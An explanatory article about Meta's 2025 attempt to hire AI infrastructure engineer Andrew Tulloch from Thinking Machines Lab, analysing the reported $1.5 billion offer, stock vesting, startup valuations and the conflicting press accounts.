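# Mark Zuckerberg's 2025 recruitment of Andrew Tulloch from Thinking Machines Lab

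## Andrew Tulloch, Thinking Machines Lab and Meta in early 2025

Andrew Tulloch is an Australian engineer who builds the computing systems used to train large AI models. In mid-2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, tried to hire him from Thinking Machines Lab, a San Francisco AI startup that Tulloch had co-founded a few months earlier. Jin and Hagey (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Thanks for Your $1 Billion Job Offer, Mark Zuckerberg. I'm Gonna Pass* that the offer could have been worth as much as $1.5 billion. Meta disputed this description. Tulloch declined, but he joined Meta in October 2025 on terms that neither side has published, and left in September 2026.

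### Tulloch's career before 2025

Tulloch grew up in Perth and studied mathematics at the University of Sydney and at Cambridge, according to his homepage. Jin and Hagey report that he had the highest grades of any science student at Sydney, and IQ.wiki's *Andrew Tulloch* adds that he received a University Medal. His first job was in finance. The Org's *Andrew Tulloch*, a career profile, lists him at Goldman Sachs from November 2010, working on financial products and trading strategies, and at Facebook from April 2012.

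Tulloch spent 18 months at Facebook working on machine learning (software that learns from examples) before he left for a master's degree at Cambridge. He then moved to California to work in the company's AI research group, and rose to distinguished engineer, one of its highest technical ranks. Mike Vernal, a former Facebook executive who overlapped with him, told Jin and Hagey that Tulloch "was definitely known as an extreme genius". Sources usually give his time at the company as 11 years, as does 凤凰网科技's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026), a Chinese summary of a later Wall Street Journal story. The Org's dates, April 2012 to September 2023, add up to slightly more and include the Cambridge year.

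Tulloch joined OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in October 2023 and stayed 13 months. He worked on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. He lists GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o3 as models he helped train. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 and o3 in 2025, after he had left.

### What an engineer of training systems does

A neural network contains a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Engineers train it by showing it a batch of examples, measuring its error, adjusting every weight slightly to reduce that error, and repeating this many thousands of times. A single processor would take far too long to train a large model, so engineers divide each batch among many GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI. After every step, the GPUs have to combine their corrections before any of them can continue.

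Tulloch worked on an early and influential version of this. *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD* (Goyal, Dollár and colleagues, 2017), a Facebook paper with Tulloch among its nine authors, showed that an image-recognition network that took 29 hours to train on 8 GPUs could be trained in one hour on 256, with no loss of accuracy. Using 32 times as many GPUs made training about 29 times faster, close to the ideal 32-fold speedup.

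With 256 GPUs, the team fed the network 8,192 images at each step instead of 256, so each pass through the data made far fewer corrections to the network's weights. To compensate, the team made each correction larger by multiplying the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, by the same factor of 32. The reasoning was that 32 small steps in nearly the same direction end up in about the same place as one step 32 times as long. That assumption fails at the start of training, when the network is changing fast and the direction shifts from one step to the next. The team therefore began with the small learning rate and raised it gradually over the first five passes through the data.

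Much of the skill lies in details that look trivial. For example, the standard routine for pooling results across GPUs adds them up, but the mathematics calls for an average. An engineer who overlooks this changes the size of every correction. Goyal and colleagues warned that such mistakes produce models that still train, but with a higher error than they should have, and that the cause can be hard to find.

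At larger scale, hardware becomes the main problem. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's engineers reported 466 interruptions, 419 of them unexpected, during 54 days of training their largest model at the time. The run used 16,384 GPUs, and *MoFa* (2025) puts the rate at one failure every three hours. The engineers attributed about 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. They also found that one slow GPU could hold up thousands of others while looking like a slow network connection, and that midday heat changed the speed of the whole run by 1 or 2%. They still kept the system doing useful work more than 90% of the time, which is what such engineers are paid to do, because every idle hour on a cluster that size wastes more than 16,000 GPU-hours.

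Some faults take much longer to find. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a run on about 32,000 GPUs in which 37 interruptions came from machines producing wrong numbers. Engineers traced all 37 to seven machines, and individual investigations lasted from several hours to several days. Smaller clusters have problems too. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites Solar Open, a Korean-built model whose developers lost 22% of their measured throughput when they went from 16 machines to 60, and at one point waited more than eight hours for a run to start.

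Experienced people are scarce because many of these faults hardly show up on a small cluster, so nobody can learn to deal with them at a university or on rented machines. A cluster of 16,000 top-end GPUs costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A handful of companies own one, and each entrusts its largest runs to a fairly small group. Tulloch had belonged to such groups at two of those companies. It is harder to establish how much he personally contributed to the results. His name is seventh of nine on the 2017 paper, and the OpenAI models had large teams behind them. The best evidence that he was unusual is how hard well-informed employers tried to hire him, starting long before 2025.

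### OpenAI's approach in 2016

OpenAI began as a nonprofit laboratory in December 2015. Ten weeks later, its co-founder Greg Brockman wrote to Elon Musk, who had promised much of the money, to ask how much the laboratory should pay. The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of correspondence released through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and through OpenAI's own posts. OpenAI's standard offer to new recruits was a $175,000 salary and a $125,000 annual bonus. Brockman wrote that Tulloch was making $800,000 a year at Facebook, a lot of it in stock.

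So OpenAI was asking Tulloch to give up about half a million dollars a year. "Andrew is very close to saying yes," Brockman reported, but Tulloch was worried about the size of the pay cut. Brockman expected him to negotiate, and asked Musk whether to hold firm and tell Tulloch to come only if he was excited enough to accept the cut. Musk answered that night, "Let's go higher," and Brockman agreed. Tulloch stayed at Facebook anyway. Jin and Hagey note that he joined OpenAI only seven years later, when ChatGPT was already famous.

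Tulloch's pay in 2016 was high but not extraordinary. Brockman's comparisons also list Ian Goodfellow, then a leading researcher at Google, at $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock a year, and a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's AI research group to another of OpenAI's founders. These numbers deserve more trust than most figures for AI pay, because Brockman was writing privately to the man who would have to fund OpenAI's response. But they are still second-hand, and Brockman presumably got the $800,000 figure from Tulloch, or from someone close to him, during a negotiation.

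### How stock pay works

A pay package is the salary, any signing money, bonuses and stock that an employer offers over several years. For senior people at large technology companies, stock is usually the biggest part. The employer promises a number of shares, which the employee comes to own on a schedule, a process called vesting. If a company promises an engineer 4,000 shares when each trades at $500, the grant is worth $2 million on paper. If it vests evenly over four years, the engineer receives 1,000 shares a year, and someone who resigns after two years keeps 2,000 shares and normally loses the rest. Some contracts also delay all vesting for a year, so the first 1,000 shares arrive together after twelve months and an engineer who leaves after eleven gets none.

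Much of Tulloch's $800,000 was stock that had not yet vested. To leave Facebook, he had to accept a smaller salary and give up shares the company had already promised him. A rival that wants to hire someone in this position often has to compensate them for the loss.

It also means that a package has no single value. In the example above, the $2 million becomes $4 million if the share price doubles and $1 million if it halves. Guaranteed pay is the part that depends on neither performance nor the share price. Maximum value is what the package would pay if the employee earned every bonus in full and the stock did very well. The gap between the two can be very large even in a modest offer, as Brockman's email illustrates.

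Of OpenAI's standard offer in 2016, only the $175,000 salary was certain. The $125,000 bonus depended on a performance review and could turn out to be zero or well over the full amount. A recruit could also take the bonus as stock connected with Y Combinator, the startup investor that Altman then ran. Nobody would be able to sell that stock for eight years, so Brockman discounted its value by 20% for each year. That left about 17% of the final value, so stock he counted as $125,000 stood for roughly $750,000 at the end of the eight years. A newspaper could therefore defensibly report the job as paying $175,000, $300,000 or $925,000 a year, depending on whether it counted only the salary, added the $125,000 bonus, or used the stock's projected final value instead. The $1.5 billion reported for Tulloch is comparable to the $925,000 figure, since it assumes top bonuses and extraordinary stock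 performance.

Vesting matters especially in California because employers there have few other ways to keep people. In many places, a company can require its staff to sign a non-compete clause, a promise not to work for a rival for some time after leaving. California's Business and Professions Code makes these clauses void for ordinary employees. The main exception is that people who sell a business, or their share of one, may agree not to compete with the buyer. Trade-secret law still prohibits a researcher from taking code or documents, but he can resign and immediately join a competitor with everything he knows about training models. He loses his unvested stock when he leaves, though a rich enough competitor can replace it.

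### Thinking Machines Lab

The same freedom of movement made Thinking Machines Lab possible. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, left in September 2024 and began recruiting former colleagues. Tulloch left OpenAI that November and co-founded the new company in January. Veeravalli (2026), in *Thinking Machines Lab*, names six founders, all from OpenAI: Murati, Barret Zoph, John Schulman, Lilian Weng, Luke Metz and Tulloch. Schulman had co-founded OpenAI. Tulloch and Metz had been senior technical staff there, working on large-scale training infrastructure and model evaluation systems.

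Murati announced the company on February 18, 2025. According to SiliconANGLE's *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati launches Thinking Machines Lab* (2025), it had 29 employees, with Murati as chief executive, Zoph as chief technology officer and Schulman as chief research officer. The founders said little about what they would sell. They planned models that could handle text, images and other media, and that customers could adapt to their own needs. They also promised to publish papers and code. They were more definite about infrastructure, Tulloch's line of work. The launch post described "infrastructure quality as a top priority", on the grounds that researchers get little done on unreliable systems.

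In July, Thinking Machines Lab said it had raised $2 billion. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led the round, and Nvidia, AMD, Cisco, Accel, ServiceNow and Jane Street joined it. Soni (2025) pointed out in *Mira Murati's AI startup Thinking Machines raises $2 billion in a16z-led round* that the company had no revenue and nothing on sale. Hinchliffe (2025), in *Mira Murati’s record-breaking $2 billion seed round made the impossible possible*, called the deal the largest seed round ever. A seed round is a startup's first substantial sale of shares.

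Press reports give two valuations for this round, $10 billion and $12 billion, and both are right. A valuation is the price of the whole company implied by what investors paid for their share. Bloomberg's *Murati’s Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025), citing people familiar with the deal, gives the figure before the investment. Adding the $2 billion in new cash brings the valuation to $12 billion.

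By the end of July the staff had grown to roughly 50. Investors had valued the company, excluding its cash, at about $200 million per employee, at a time when it had little besides its employees. That makes the sums Meta was soon discussing look less strange. At the July valuation, each 1% of the company that a co-founder owned was worth $120 million on paper. Unlike Meta's shares, which trade every day, a stake in a private company can be turned into money only when someone is able and willing to buy it. Founders' shares also often vest over time, so founders who leave early can lose part of their stake.

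### Llama 4 and Meta Superintelligence Labs

Meta had far more money than Thinking Machines Lab, but its latest model disappointed in the spring of 2025. Its Llama models, whose weights outsiders can download and run, had earned it a good reputation among developers. On April 5 it released two versions of Llama 4, Scout and Maverick, and advertised Maverick's very high ranking on LMArena, a site where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It soon emerged that the ranked version was an experimental one that Meta had tuned for conversation and that developers could not download. LMArena's operators said Meta should have made this clearer. When they tested the released version, it ranked far lower. Many developers found the new models weak at programming, and Meta then postponed the release of Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model.

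Meta had plenty of chips and data, so a shortage of either did not cause the setback. Zuckerberg evidently concluded that he lacked people, because he began recruiting researchers himself with personal messages and very large offers. In June, Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, which prepares data for training models, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Zuckerberg also asked Murati about buying Thinking Machines Lab.

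On June 30, 2025, Zuckerberg told Meta's employees that he was gathering the company's AI work into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, with Wang as chief AI officer. Superintelligence means AI that is much more capable than people at nearly everything. The division included Meta's existing research group, where Tulloch had once worked, and the teams behind Llama and the company's AI products. Wang formed a small group within the division to build Meta's most advanced models, and it became known as TBD Lab. Most of the people Zuckerberg wanted for that work were at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or startups founded by former OpenAI staff.

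## Meta's attempt to buy Thinking Machines Lab and hire its staff

### The approach to Murati

Before he tried to recruit Tulloch, Zuckerberg tried to buy the whole company. Jin and Hagey wrote on August 1, 2025, that he had approached Murati "a few months" earlier. He did so no later than June 20, because The Verge reported that day that Meta had held talks to buy Thinking Machines and two other AI startups, according to Reuters' *Meta Held Talks To Buy Thinking Machines, Perplexity, And Safe Superintelligence* (2025). Perplexity makes an AI search engine. Safe Superintelligence is the startup of Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder of OpenAI.

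A purchase would have suited Zuckerberg's plans. Goldman (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg has an AI talent problem*, reported rumours that Zuckerberg was assembling a superintelligence team of 50 people. Thinking Machines Lab grew to about that size over the summer, and many of its staff had already worked together at OpenAI. Buying the company also had a legal advantage over hiring its staff, because California allows non-compete agreements for people who sell a business, and Meta could have asked Murati and her co-founders to sign one.

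Murati said no, but it is less clear whether Zuckerberg made a formal offer. Jin and Hagey write that he "offered to buy" the startup. Alex Heath, who writes the newsletter Sources, reported in *Thinking Machines is nothing without its people* (2026) that the talks "didn't get far", and Infinity Compliance's *Twist and turns at AI startup Thinking Machines* says Meta discussed a purchase but never reached a deal. These accounts are compatible if Zuckerberg raised the idea in conversation and Murati turned it down before anyone drew up terms. None of them mentions a written offer with a price and conditions for Thinking Machines Lab's board to consider. But all three rely on unnamed sources, so there could have been a written proposal that nobody has disclosed.

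Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told the Journal that Meta was not interested in acquiring Thinking Machines Lab. Jin and Hagey report this in the present tense, as Meta's position in August. By then Murati had refused, and investors had valued the company at $12 billion. Meta could well have wanted the company in the spring and lost interest by August. Jin and Hagey do not report that Stone denied Zuckerberg had asked.

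### The $1 billion purchase price

Many later articles say Meta bid $1 billion for the whole company. Jin and Hagey give no price for the bid. The "$1 Billion Job Offer" in their headline is the pay package for Tulloch. Because their article opens with the attempt to buy the company, a writer summarising it in a hurry could easily mistake the headline figure for the price of the bid.

Several writers mistakenly reported that Meta offered $1 billion for the startup. Oneindia attributes this claim to the Wall Street Journal, which had not reported such an offer. Telecom Live's *Angry at Mira Murati for refusing Meta’s $1 Billion Job Offer* wrongly states in its headline that Murati refused a job worth $1 billion, and in its text that she refused to sell her company for the same sum. Bizz Buzz's *Mira Murati Rejected $1 Billion from Meta* (2025) had published the claim of a "$1 billion acquisition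 offer" by August 6, five days after the Journal's story. Neither Oneindia nor Bizz Buzz cites any source for the bid except the Journal. The figure therefore most likely began as a misreading in the first days of August, although it is unclear who made the mistake first.

It then spread to better-known outlets. In October 2025 Fortune (2025) wrote of "reported billion-dollar offers to acquire her company and poach her talent", which merges the two stories. The Next Web (2026) still put the offer for the company at "roughly $1 billion" the following April. The same article links the $1.5 billion package to Tulloch's October move, although that figure comes from the offer he had refused in the summer. Reuters, in its October story on Tulloch, and NDTV's *What Meta Did After Mira Murati Rejected Mark Zuckerberg's Offer* kept closer to the original and described the bid without a price.

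The $1 billion figure is also implausibly low. It would have been half of what the company was about to raise and a tenth of its July valuation, excluding the new cash. Meta had just paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, and according to the Journal it later offered one of Murati's co-founders about as much as it had supposedly offered for all of them together. A spring bid could have been below the July valuation, since investors may not yet have settled on a price, but probably not that far below.

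BGR's *Thinking Machines Lab AI Engineers Refused Meta's $1 Billion Hiring Offers* gives a more believable version, a "multibillion deal" similar to the Scale AI purchase. BGR published it before Tulloch's name was widely known, and suggested that Murati might have been the person offered $1 billion. The article names no source for "multibillion", which may be a guess based on the Scale AI deal. Nobody has published a reliable price, and there may never have been one.

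### The offers to staff

Jin and Hagey report that in the weeks after Murati refused to sell the company, Zuckerberg approached more than a dozen of its roughly 50 employees about jobs at Meta.

Kylie Robison first reported the offers in Wired on July 29, three days before the Journal named Tulloch. According to Asianet Newsable's account of her report, one offer exceeded $1 billion over several years and the others ranged from $200 million to $500 million over four years. Some offers guaranteed $50 million to $100 million in the first year.

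The guarantee makes these offers easier to assess than most reported AI pay. Spread evenly over four years, $200 million is $50 million a year and $500 million is $125 million, so the guaranteed first-year money was about as large as an average year's pay. Wired's figures do not show which guarantee went with which total, so the guaranteed share could have been anywhere from a tenth of the package ($50 million of $500 million) to half ($100 million of $200 million). What Meta promised for the remaining three years is unknown, though at this level it was probably mostly stock.

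Stone disputed the report in a Threads post quoted in TechRepublic's *Meta's Reported Billion-Dollar AI Poaching Attempt Failed* (2025). He wrote that it "isn't right in various ways", that Meta had made offers "only to a handful of people", and that "while there was one sizeable offer, the details are off". India Weekly quotes a longer version that he gave to Wired, in which he also asked who was "spinning this narrative and why".

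Wired's and Stone's accounts agree more than the tone of Stone's reply suggests. In both, Meta made offers to several people at Thinking Machines Lab, and one offer stood out from the rest. Their numbers do not conflict either, because Wired counted more than a dozen people whom Meta had contacted, while Stone counted only those who received offers. A company that contacts a dozen engineers may well make offers to four or five. The accounts mainly disagree about amounts and terms, and Stone gave no specifics to check. His statement that "the details are off" would be true if the largest offer had been a fifth of the reported size, or if Wired had only got the number of years wrong.

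Stone did not claim that anyone had accepted. Most retellings include the sentence "not a single person has taken the offer", but they differ on who said it. India Weekly and NDTV's *No One From Team Accepted Meta's Big Offer* attribute it to Murati, while Storyboard18's *Mark Zuckerberg's billion-dollar AI bids fail to lure talent* attributes it to Wired's sources, so it is safer not to treat it as an on-the-record statement by Murati. The claim itself is well supported, because Jin and Hagey reported that Tulloch refused and that none of his colleagues left either.

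### How far to trust the figures

Everyone who could have known the amounts had a reason to distort them. An engineer with a large offer looks more valuable if the press reports its maximum value. Thinking Machines Lab, which had no product, gained a reputation as a place that people would not leave even for a fortune. Stephanie Palazzolo reported in The Information that Murati sent her staff a flattering news story about Meta's attempt to hire them. In the same Slack message, Murati told them not to gloat, because the attention was a distraction and they had not yet built anything. This shows that the coverage pleased the company's leadership, but not that anyone there supplied the numbers.

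Meta, by contrast, had an interest in playing down its offers. Each large figure in the press raises what the next candidate will ask for and gives thousands of existing employees a reason to ask why they earn so much less. Earlier in July, Zuckerberg had denied reports of $200 million packages, and Zafar's *Mark Zuckerberg’s $1 Billion Offer To Poach Talent* included that denial alongside Wired's new figures. Ruoming Pang's package, covered later in this history, is the best test of that denial.

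In *Meta's 'Anti-Godfather' Offers*, the technology writer M.G. Siegler called Stone's response a "weak attempt at a non-denial" and said Meta was arguing over semantics. He wrote that the money of course depended on milestones and time, but that the offers were still incredible. Siegler is right that an offer with such conditions can still be large, but the conditions greatly affect its size, especially if most of it was Meta stock.

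The Journal's article strengthens Wired's, since two teams of reporters had now reported an offer of more than $1 billion. But they may have spoken to some of the same people, and in a company of 50, a reporter can easily hear the same rumour about a colleague's offer from two people. It is reasonable to believe that Meta made one exceptional offer and several very large ones, because Stone conceded the exceptional offer and his "handful" is consistent with the others. The range of $200 million to $500 million is plausible but unconfirmed. Nobody has published an offer letter, so these totals are best read as maximums unless a source says that some part was guaranteed.

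### How Zuckerberg's approaches ran

According to Wired, Zuckerberg usually began by messaging a candidate himself on WhatsApp. Candidates who were willing to talk then had a long call with him, and later spoke with Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, and other executives. Goldman reported in June that Zuckerberg was also said to be recruiting in person at his homes in Lake Tahoe and Palo Alto. Both Zuckerberg and Wang messaged Tulloch.

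At a large company, a recruiter normally makes the first contact, engineers then test the candidate, and a senior executive appears near the end, if at all. Zuckerberg made the first contact himself. He had no need to test people whose work at OpenAI was well known, and he was one of very few people at Meta who could discuss hundreds of millions of dollars without asking anyone. A personal message from the chief executive is also harder to ignore than one from a recruiter.

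The method had drawbacks. Candidates who hear first from the chief executive learn how badly the company wants them, and can negotiate accordingly. Meta also contacted a quarter of the small startup's employees within a few weeks, so they could tell each other what Meta was offering and whether they were tempted.

### Why the staff refused

Wired's sources gave two reasons that concerned Meta itself. One was Wang, who was to lead the new division. Outlook Business' *Mira Murati’s AI Start-Up TML's Researchers Reject Meta’s $1 Billion Job Offer* describes criticism of his relative inexperience in leading fundamental research. Wang had built Scale AI into a large business, but it prepared training data for other companies' models. The people Meta was trying to hire had helped build ChatGPT, and some had managed research teams.

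The other was Meta's product plan, which centred on putting advanced models into features of Facebook and Instagram. This did not inspire researchers who hoped to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI smarter than a human at most tasks. This explanation has some independent support, as Jin and Hagey heard much the same about OpenAI researchers who turned Meta down, some of whom did not want their work to end up in a product that existed mainly to sell advertising. The staff of Thinking Machines Lab had already said no when Zuckerberg described a grander aim in a blog post, "Personal Superintelligence", which BGR dates to just before Meta's quarterly results that week.

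Jin and Hagey put more weight on loyalty to Murati. At OpenAI she had a reputation for emotional intelligence and a lack of ego, and more than 20 colleagues followed her to the new company. Schulman came too, although he had moved to Anthropic only a few months before. Murati kept the hierarchy flat, and even senior researchers had the title "Member of Technical Staff". This makes loyalty a plausible motive, but people who join a startup at the beginning also receive shares on the best terms they will ever get, so they may have followed Murati out of trust, as a good investment, or both.

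The founders of Thinking Machines Lab could turn Meta down without choosing principle over money, because their own shares were also valuable. At the July valuation, a 2% stake was worth $240 million on paper, which is within the range of Meta's reported offers. Heath reports that by late 2025 Murati was trying to raise money at a valuation of about $50 billion, which would have made the same stake worth $1 billion, ignoring the shares that new investors would receive. The company has not published how its founders and staff divided the shares, so it is impossible to say how many of them held this much. Those who did had to choose between the risk of holding a private company's shares and the risk of holding Meta's. TechRepublic says that independence mattered more to the founders than any amount of money, but it quotes nobody at the company saying so.

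Fortune (2026) pointed out that Meta and Google were offering stock that employees could sometimes sell within months, while a young startup's options might take years to pay anything. When a group of employees left Thinking Machines Lab in January 2026, a former OpenAI researcher in touch with the staff told Fortune that the departures "have more to do with money than otherwise". The remark is second-hand and concerns a time when the company was struggling to raise its next round, but it suggests that the unanimous refusal in July was partly due to how valuable the shares then looked.

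Some of Murati's closest colleagues also came to disagree with her about selling. Infinity Compliance reports that Zoph, Metz and Sam Schoenholz, a leading researcher, had urged her to strike a deal, and mentions Meta's interest and her closer ties with Anthropic's chief executive as possible routes to one. The account does not date their advice, but if they gave it while Zuckerberg was still asking, the company was already divided in the weeks when its staff appeared united in turning Meta down.

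## The reported $1.5 billion offer and Tulloch's refusal

Tulloch was Zuckerberg's "chief target" at Thinking Machines Lab, according to Jin and Hagey. Stone acknowledged "one sizeable offer", which was almost certainly the one to Tulloch. Zuckerberg and Wang both messaged Tulloch repeatedly, asking him to join Meta. They had some reason to expect him to listen, because he had spent 11 years at Meta and other former employees had returned. Zuckerberg had hired few people from Anthropic, but the two whom Jin and Hagey name, Joel Pobar and Anton Bakhtin, had each previously spent several years at Meta.

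### What the Journal reported

Jin and Hagey report that Zuckerberg offered Tulloch "a billion-dollar package", which could have been worth as much as $1.5 billion over at least six years "with top bonuses and extraordinary stock ...". They attribute both figures to people familiar with the matter, without indicating which side those people were on.

The $1.5 billion is therefore a maximum, conditional on Tulloch's bonuses and Meta's share price, and the six years are a minimum. The meaning of the $1 billion is less clear. The most natural reading is the package's value at the share price on the day of the offer, since employers usually describe stock awards that way. But it could also include bonuses that Tulloch would have had to earn, or assume some rise in the shares. Jin and Hagey do not describe any part of it as guaranteed pay.

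The offer was made before August 2025, when the Journal published its story, although many later accounts date it to that month. Wired described an offer of more than $1 billion on July 29, without naming the recipient, and Zafar wrote the next day that the candidate had already rejected it. Most of the campaign probably took place in June and July, since Wang came to Meta only in June and Zuckerberg turned to Murati's staff after she had refused to sell.

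Thinking Machines Lab was raising its $2 billion in the same weeks, and Bloomberg reported on June 23 that the company had collected nearly all of it. As a co-founder, Tulloch presumably knew what investors were paying for the company's shares when he turned Zuckerberg down.

### What Meta denied

Stone told Jin and Hagey that their description of the offer was "inaccurate and ridiculous", and that any compensation package depends on the stock rising. He did not give a correct figure.

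He rejected the description of the offer, but he did not deny that Meta had made one, that Zuckerberg and Wang had pursued Tulloch, or that Tulloch had said no. He also did not retract his earlier acknowledgement, quoted by TechRepublic, of one large offer. Both sides agree that an offer existed but dispute its size and terms.

His remark about the stock contradicts the Journal less than it seems to, because Jin and Hagey had already written that the top figure required extraordinary stock performance. The remark is a fair objection to the claim that Meta offered Tulloch $1.5 billion, which they did not make. It applies more to their headline, which refers to a "$1 Billion Job Offer" without mentioning any conditions.

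Taken literally, the remark is also odd, because an ordinary grant of shares keeps some value when the price falls and becomes worthless only if the company fails. Some other awards do depend on a rise. A stock option is the right to buy a share later at a price fixed today, so options on $1 billion of shares pay nothing if the price stays flat and $500 million if it rises by half. Companies can also promise shares that vest only once the price passes a target. If Meta's offer consisted mostly of such awards, Stone was right, and even the $1 billion was conditional. He may equally have been speaking loosely about ordinary stock.

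Both sides may therefore have been honest. If, for example, Meta offered $300 million in ordinary shares and the rest in awards tied to ambitious share-price targets, it would have been reasonable for someone close to Tulloch to call that a billion-dollar package and for Meta's spokesman to find the description ridiculous.

Siegler was less inclined to believe Meta. He thought there was "way too much smoke around these offers for there to be no fire", and noted that Zuckerberg was publicly explaining why such pay made sense while his press office disputed the reports of it. That is good evidence that Meta was willing to pay exceptional sums, but it doesn't establish that it offered this one. The Journal repeated the $1.5 billion figure, with both conditions, in its September 2026 story on Tulloch's departure from Meta, according to a summary by 凤凰网科技. The summary contains no new evidence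 for the figure, and Meta declined to comment on his departure.

### The arithmetic of the package

Because nobody has published the terms, calculations can only illustrate how such a package might have worked.

Spread evenly over six years, $1.5 billion is $250 million a year, about 300 times what Tulloch reportedly earned at Facebook in 2016, and $1 billion is about $167 million a year. Over eight years, which "at least six" allows, the yearly amounts would be about $188 million and $125 million.

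The length also affects the comparison with his colleagues. Wired put the largest of the other offers at $500 million over four years, or $125 million a year. Tulloch's $1 billion over six years was twice that total but only a third more per year. A longer schedule raises the total, but the employee has to stay longer to receive all of it. With equal yearly vesting, someone who left after two years would keep a third of a six-year grant and half of a four-year one.

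To see what the stock would have to do, suppose that the whole $1 billion was ordinary Meta stock, counted at the price on the day of the offer, and that it vested in six equal yearly parts. Each part is worth about $167 million at the starting price. If the shares rise 12% a year, the first part is worth $187 million when it vests and the sixth $329 million, and the six together come to about $1.5 billion. Other rates give these totals:

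| Yearly change in Meta's share price | Total value of the six parts as they vest |
|---|---|
| Falls 10% | $0.70 billion |
| No change | $1.00 billion |
| Rises 5% | $1.19 billion |
| Rises 12% | $1.51 billion |
| Rises 20% | $1.99 billion |

But 12% a year is hardly extraordinary. The American stock market has returned about 10% a year over the long run, including dividends. A rise of 20% a year, which shareholders would call very good, would bring the total to almost $2 billion, far above the reported maximum. The bonuses make the mismatch worse, because any part of the extra $500 million that came from them would reduce the growth needed from the stock.

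So the package was probably not $1 billion of ordinary stock plus bonuses. A large part of it may have been cash. If half was fixed and half was stock, the shares would have to rise 20% a year for the total to reach $1.5 billion. If three-quarters was fixed, they would have to rise by about a third a year. That growth could fairly be called "extraordinary", but Meta would have had to promise one engineer $750 million regardless of its share price, which is hard to believe and impossible to reconcile with Stone's statement.

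Alternatively, the $1 billion figure may already have included an expected rise in the share price. A grant worth $600 million on the day of the offer would pay about $1 billion in total if the price rose 15% a year, and $1.5 billion if it rose 27%. Awards tied to price targets would have a similar effect. Both versions fit the Journal's wording and Stone's objection better than the simple one does, and in both the offer was worth well under $1 billion when Zuckerberg made it. Or perhaps the sources or the reporters chose a strong adjective without doing the calculation.

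### Comparison with a founder's stake

If Tulloch had accepted, he would have given up some or all of his shares in Thinking Machines Lab. The number he held is not public. The stake that would have matched Meta's offer on paper depends heavily on the company's valuation.

| Valuation of Thinking Machines Lab | Value of 1% | Stake worth $1 billion | Stake worth $1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12 billion (July 2025 round) | $120 million | 8.3% | 12.5% |
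| $50 billion (late 2025 talks) | $500 million | 2% | 3% |
| $40 billion (September 2026 talks) | $400 million | 2.5% | 3.75% |

At the July price, Tulloch's stake was probably worth less than the $1.5 billion maximum. If each of the six founders had held the 12.5% needed to match it, together they would have owned three-quarters of the company. The July investors had about a sixth, which would have left about 8% for more than 40 other employees and future hires. Murati, as chief executive, may also have had more than an equal share. Six stakes of 8.3% would have totaled half the company, which is more plausible, so Tulloch's shares could conceivably have been worth about $1 billion.

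The two higher valuations came later. Juby Babu of Reuters, relaying a Bloomberg story, wrote in November 2025 that the startup was in early talks at roughly $50 billion, and that some sources thought it could reach $60 billion. The Next Web's *Thinking Machines is in talks to raise $6bn, The Information reports* (2026) adds that those talks failed. New talks, first reported in The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions*, followed in September 2026 at a valuation of $40 billion or more before the investment. Tulloch could not have known this in July 2025, but he could have guessed it, because investors had just valued a company with no product at $12 billion, and AI startups that released something good were raising money at several times their previous valuation within a year.

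A founder's percentage also shrinks when a startup raises money, because the company normally issues new shares. This is called dilution. In July 2025, investors put $2 billion into Thinking Machines Lab, which was priced at $10 billion before the investment, and so received one-sixth of a $12 billion company. A founder who had owned 6% was left with 5%, but the stake was still worth $600 million. Dilution matters when estimating what a stake will be worth in the future. If the company had raised $5 billion and been worth $50 billion with the new money included, the new investors would have owned a tenth, and a founder would have needed 3.33% beforehand to finish with 3%.

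Selling the shares is the bigger difficulty. A founder of a private company must find a buyer, often needs the company's consent, and may have to wait for a takeover or a stock market listing. Fortune noted in January 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were talking about listing within a year or two, and that staff at younger laboratories would probably wait much longer. In 2016, Brockman applied a discount of 20% a year to OpenAI's stock bonus. At that rate, shares that a founder expects to sell in five years are worth about a third of their paper value.

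Founders are also usually paid after investors when a startup is sold, because investors tend to buy preferred shares, which entitle them to get their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything. If the July investors had standard terms and Thinking Machines Lab later sold for $2 billion, the founders could receive nothing. If Meta's share price had fallen by the same proportion, five-sixths, a grant to Tulloch of $1 billion in ordinary stock would still have been worth about $167 million.

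For someone who cared only about money and disliked risk, Meta's offer was therefore better than all but a very large founder's stake. The stake could be the better choice for someone who thought Thinking Machines Lab had a good chance of becoming four or five times more valuable, as people who have just co-founded a company usually do. Tulloch had also been there for only about six months, so if his shares were on the common schedule, in which nothing vests for the first year, leaving would have meant giving up all of them.

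### Why Tulloch refused

Tulloch does not appear to have explained his decision in public. The Journal's article contains no comment from him, and Boss Hunting, an Australian lifestyle site, wrote on August 6 that nobody at Thinking Machines Lab had publicly said why he and his colleagues turned Meta down. Explanations of his refusal are guesses from his circumstances, and they also have to be consistent with his joining Meta in October, on terms that remain undisclosed.

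Boss Hunting and Siegler both explain Tulloch's refusal with the reasons that OpenAI researchers gave for refusing Meta. According to Jin and Hagey, those researchers thought OpenAI was the closest to artificial general intelligence, preferred a smaller company, and did not want their work to serve a product driven mainly by advertising. The first reason cannot have been Tulloch's, since he had left OpenAI for a startup that had not yet released a model. The third fits him poorly, since he had worked for 11 years at Meta, which depends on advertising, and Gulf News' *Who is Andrew Tulloch?* mentions that his personal website describes early work there on advertising algorithms. A preference for a small company is more plausible, because he had just helped start one and, as one of six founders, had more say in its direction than he could have expected at Meta.

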